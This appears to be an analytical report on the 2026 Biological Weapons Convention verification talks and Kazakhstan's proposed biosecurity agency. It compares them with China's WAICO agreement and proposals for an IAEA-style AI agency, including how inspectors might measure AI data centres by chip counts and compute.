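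The February session began with about 60 per cent of the text agreed, formally or informally, and ended with 75 per cent. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reported Meyer's warning that the rest might be the hardest. By 18 August, the second day of the ninth session, delegates had formally agreed on 90.6 per cent. After the session the figure was 93.5 per cent, including text agreed only informally.

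These percentages may overstate how close the report is to completion. Every agreed paragraph is provisional until the whole report passes, and on 17 August several delegations refused to confirm wording they had informally accepted in earlier consultations. Meyer closed the meeting early and told everyone to go home and consider whether they wanted "to be serious".

CBW Events identified Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. Russia objects to observers speaking at BWC meetings, which affects the cooperation fund because some donors would attend as observers. Russia also wants states to consider its proposal for reports on military laboratories abroad.

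The same daily reports show that the United States was also causing difficulties. In August it questioned references to legally binding verification, opposed money from donors that are not states parties, such as the EU, and wanted to delete a mention of biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin. Every other delegation that spoke about the funding question disagreed with the United States. Iran and the United States both asked for more time on another passage.

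Two of the remaining disputes would matter a great deal to any future agency. One is whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus. The other is whether the annual meeting of states parties may make substantive decisions or must leave them to the Review Conference every five years. An agency needs a governing body that can act between Review Conferences, and some states are resisting even a modest version of one. Meyer set both disputes aside at the start of the August session, and CBW Events reported no settlement of either by the end of the session.

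Negotiations on verification have gone better than their history would suggest. By February 2026 there was a clear consensus that the 2027 Review Conference should set up the new working group, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates still disagreed about what the group should cover. The United States wanted to limit verification to the ban on weapons and the duty to destroy them. Others wanted it to cover the whole treaty, in some cases so that they could also check whether rich countries were sharing technology. In August delegates agreed on most of the outstanding text by borrowing language from Article I.

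On 21 August Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that some delegates had begun to ask privately whether another forum would serve better. Guthrie thought the obvious choice was the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol could support investigations of alleged attacks, but it has no equivalent of Article X, so developing countries would lose the provision many of them value most.

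### The US proposal on AI and Kazakhstan's renewed call

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. Such a system might compare a country's declarations with its scientific publications, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flag discrepancies. This could make it easier to monitor the large number of laboratories, which Kazakhstan had cited as one reason negotiations on verification would take time. But states would have to agree on what data to supply and who would run the system. People would also have to visit suspicious sites, because software cannot determine from a purchase order how a laboratory intends to use a fermenter.

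The proposal seems to have had little effect on the Geneva negotiations. CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session describe several US positions on verification and funding, but no US plan for AI. When Meyer opened the session, he argued for finishing the report quickly, citing reports that AI had designed viruses unknown in nature.

Kazakhstan has continued to pursue its own plan. On 10 November 2026 its foreign minister, Mukhtar Tileuberdi, asked other countries at a collective security forum in Moscow to help create the agency on the basis of the BWC. In the remarks quoted in *Казахстан выступил за создание международного агентства по биобезопасности* (2026), by the Russian news agency Prime, he mentioned neither the Security Council nor AI. Moscow was a useful place to make the appeal because Russia's support depends on who would control the agency, which Tileuberdi did not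 address.

As of 5 December 2026, the Working Group had not adopted its report. Its tenth session, from 7 to 11 December, is the last under its mandate. The states parties then hold their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December, when they are due to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

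## How it compares with calls for an international AI agency

### From an "IAEA for AI" to China's proposal

Calls for an international AI agency became common in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT brought AI to most governments' attention. In May, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most powerful systems would probably need something like the IAEA. They wanted an international authority to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict the release of unsafe systems. In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only governments could create one.

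Many other people wanted an international body without inspectors. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models. Enforcing standards or restrictions was only one of these. Others included establishing scientific facts, as the UN's climate panel does, and distributing the benefits of AI.

Maas and Villalobos also warned that people who cite organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed since. Governments now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. Kazakhstan has met the same resistance in Geneva, where the Working Group has worked mostly on two small mechanisms inside the BWC.

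The UN has also avoided binding rules on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, thinks that neither can produce binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at an annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. They emphasised that each member could develop AI in line with its own circumstances. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, had asked for an authority that could overrule a country's own developers.

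Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argued for a WAICO that would set binding safety standards and monitor compliance in *Should AI Be Organized?*, published in Völkerrechtsblog on 24 July 2026. Huang took the IAEA as the main model but noted that its members' differing interests often cause deadlock, and therefore proposed that states start with a general treaty and add stricter protocols as they agree on them. Governments had already signed an agreement that did much less by the time the article appeared.

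### What the founding states agreed

Representatives of 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, was among them, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries joined within weeks. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India or any member of the European Union.

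According to Magliveras's article-by-article account of the agreement, WAICO has two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership. If all 29 original signatories were members, 20 could hold a meeting and 14 votes could carry a decision.

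The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that WAICO could therefore begin with three members, two of whom would make a quorum, and that a single vote might then decide a question. This could happen if the other member present abstained. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to its published decision. Three days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. The ministry still described WAICO as in preparation.

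WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match members' needs with suppliers, build members' AI skills, coordinate strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source development, support the UN's work and cooperate with other organisations. None of these involves inspection. Three days after the signing, Xinhua said in a report that membership would not unnecessarily constrain any country's AI development.

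Guterres attended the ceremony. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". WAICO gives smaller countries a seat, but it has none of the inspection powers that made the IAEA attractive as a model in 2023.

Speaking in Shanghai the day after the signing, Tokayev offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana and its Central Asian office in Kazakhstan, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body’s First Meeting* (2026). He also called for a permanent expert platform on regulation and for common standards for testing and certifying AI systems. Kazakhstan was reportedly the only one of the 29 signatories that had also joined Washington's AI Opportunity Statement.

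### What AI-governance authors take from the BWC

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the BWC with the IAEA, the OPCW, the US–Russian START treaties on nuclear arms and an export-control arrangement. Its main lesson is that verification is essential. The IAEA and the OPCW depend on their power to inspect, while the lack of verification has undermined the BWC, under which the Soviet programme went undetected until defectors exposed it.

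The conclusion is right, but the paper's own account of Iran complicates it. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, although the IAEA already had inspectors. In both cases outsiders learned of the programme from people rather than from routine checks. The cases differed afterwards because the IAEA could visit Iran's sites, establish a violation and report it. An AI agency would probably also depend on whistleblowers for its first suspicions, so it would need the right to investigate those suspicions as well as make routine visits.

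Wasil and colleagues also note that the United States rejected verification for the BWC partly to protect proprietary information. They expect governments to accept more openness about AI the more dangerous they believe it is. The biological case suggests that governments would have to see very great danger, since even the Soviet biological weapons programme did not persuade the United States to accept the verification protocol.

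Maas and Villalobos mention the BWC's Implementation Support Unit as an example of a secretariat whose limited mandate is mainly to help states carry out a treaty. An AI body of this kind would be cheap and threaten nobody, but, like the Unit, it could not tell whether a country was cheating.

### The agencies compared

There seems to be no published comparison of the IABS with an international AI agency, so this one relies on the documents themselves. WAICO and the IAEA-style agency that people called for in 2023 need separate columns because they have little in common.

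| | IABS, in Kazakhstan's 2024 draft | WAICO, in the 2026 agreement | An "IAEA for AI", as proposed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing treaty | The BWC, in force since 1975 | None before the agreement, which bans no kind of AI | None |
| Sponsor | Kazakhstan | China | OpenAI's leaders, with support from Guterres |
| Answers to | Its member states, with yearly reports to the General Assembly | Its member states | Not settled |
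| Inspection | Waits for a future annex to the BWC | None | Projects above a threshold of capability or computing power |
| Private firms | Own many of the relevant laboratories | May donate money if the Council approves | Would run most of the inspected sites |
| Decisions | Consensus where possible, with no stated alternative | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Not settled |
| Benefits for members | Help with peaceful biology | Training, technology and access to AI services | Differ between proposals |

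The existing treaty both helps and hinders Kazakhstan. IABS inspectors would already have a ban to apply. Governments have not agreed on any ban for AI, so an agency would have to wait while they decided what to forbid. But Kazakhstan also inherited the treaty's membership and its consensus rule, while the founders of an AI agency can choose their partners and write their own rules.

The sponsors differ most in what they can offer. China has a large AI industry and can provide technology, training and a headquarters. Kazakhstan has a good record on disarmament but little money or biotechnology to attract members. China's strength is also a drawback. SESEC asks whether WAICO's members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards, and Washington would be unlikely to let a body with a reputation for spreading those standards inspect American companies.

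Even with a neutral sponsor, states would still have to agree on who should control the inspectors. If an AI agency needed the Security Council's permission to inspect, the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own developers. An agency run by its members would avoid the veto, but the leading powers might refuse to join it for that reason, much as Russia has made its support for the IABS conditional on the Council's oversight.

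Companies do most of the advanced work on AI, whereas governments run many of the biological sites that worry other countries, such as biodefence laboratories. Treaties bind states, so AI inspectors would depend on governments to make their own companies admit them. Huang would give developers a place on an advisory council, with a voice equal to that of governments and affected communities. WAICO can accept company donations as long as they do not distort its purposes, but this would create a conflict of interest if WAICO ever had to inspect a donor.

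Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. WAICO will offer its benefits without requiring anything comparable, which makes membership attractive now but leaves it with less to bargain with later. The BWC's planned cooperation mechanism carries the same risk, because it would start work before any agreement on verification.

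### Inspecting a laboratory and a data centre

An inspector visiting a laboratory that keeps anthrax for vaccine research could prove little by counting the vials, because staff could grow a large batch from one vial and destroy the batch before the next visit. The fermenters and records would offer better clues, but the inspector would still have to judge what the staff intended.

An AI data centre is easier to measure. Kazakhstan is building one at Ekibastuz, a northern coal town, and The Times of Central Asia reports that the first 125-megawatt facility should open in the first half of 2027. If each advanced AI chip used about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the facility could run roughly 80,000 of them. Without having to guess anyone's intentions, an inspector could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and read the electricity meter.

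The number of chips also limits what the data centre could have produced. Assume that each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The whole facility would then perform:

80,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations a second.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. This facility could pass that threshold in less than four days, and could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in three months. An inspector could therefore be confident that nobody had used much more than that to train a model there in those three months, whereas counting a laboratory's anthrax vials doesn't limit how much anthrax it could have grown.

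Finding out what the chips were doing is much harder. Readings from the electricity meter don't reliably show whether they were training a new model, answering customers' questions or running scientific simulations. The inspector would need records of the computing jobs or access to the model itself, and the company would regard both as trade secrets. A developer could also divide the training among several sites, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of ability.

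A finished model is as easy to hide as a vial. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Even an inspector who tested the model might not learn its purpose, because a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. Nuclear-style accounting could help an agency monitor the training of large models, but after training the agency would face much the same problem as a biological inspector.

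### How far the parallel holds

The biological case is worth studying mainly for its political similarities to AI. Biology and AI are both dual-use, with large civilian industries that governments want to encourage. In both fields, people borrowed the IAEA's design before working out what inspectors would look for. Both kinds of agency would also need rival powers to admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites.

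The American objections of 2001 apply to AI with few changes. An AI company could argue that inspectors would miss a secret project while learning the methods of honest developers. It might have a stronger case than the drug companies did, because a competitor that copied a finished model would save most of the cost of developing it. Supporters of an AI agency would need a better answer than the protocol's supporters had, such as equipment that confirms how much computing a job used without revealing the job's contents.

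However, three differences make the biological case a poor guide to what is possible. The first is that AI has no equivalent of the BWC's ban. States parties to the BWC argue about how to check a rule they all accept, but an AI agency's founders would also have to write the rule. This probably makes an inspectorate harder to create, though they could choose a rule that is easy to check, such as a limit on computing power, whereas the BWC's rule depends on what biological agents are intended for.

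Another difference is that thousands of laboratories handle dangerous microbes, while only a small number of companies, mainly American and Chinese, can train the most advanced AI models. An agreement between two governments might therefore cover most of the danger. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites without a worldwide agency. But one government can stop cooperating. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia had halted inspections by August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, and the United States could not make it resume.

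The last difference is that AI chips are physical objects made by a few companies. Maas and Villalobos note that export controls already use the chokepoints in the chip supply chain, so individual governments have some leverage before any agency exists. Biology has no equivalent, because a microbe reproduces itself and ordinary companies sell most of the equipment. This is the strongest objection to the parallel, but it may weaken if developers can build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

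### What WAICO's quick founding shows

China went from a proposal to a signed agreement in less than a year, while Kazakhstan has been promoting its agency for more than six years and still has no negotiating mandate. The simplest explanation is that China avoided the need for consensus. It invited willing countries, required three ratifications and needed no permission from the United States. Kazakhstan's draft statute requires 65 ratifications, and Kazakhstan has sought approval in a forum where any one of 189 countries can object.

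The membership list suggests that WAICO's weak powers mattered at least as much. Russia and Iran had recently objected more than any other delegations in the BWC talks, yet both joined an organisation in which two-thirds of the members can outvote them. Russia has also blocked BWC meetings over observers for years, but WAICO's Council can admit non-member states and international organisations as observers, according to SESEC. Losing a vote in WAICO poses little risk to either government because the Council cannot send anyone into their laboratories or data centres.

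Coalitions have sometimes agreed on more demanding rules. In 1997 more than 120 countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, after a consensus-based UN forum had failed to agree on a ban. Members had to destroy their stockpiles and clear their minefields. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the treaty was still useful because every cleared field made people safer. An AI inspectorate without the United States would be much less useful, since it could not inspect many of the companies that build the most advanced systems.

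WAICO could still acquire stronger powers, because its Council can create new bodies by a two-thirds vote. Tokayev's proposal for common testing and certification would challenge the coalition more than the signing did. A certificate matters only if an AI system can be refused one, so members would have to decide whether to accept a refusal for one of their own companies.
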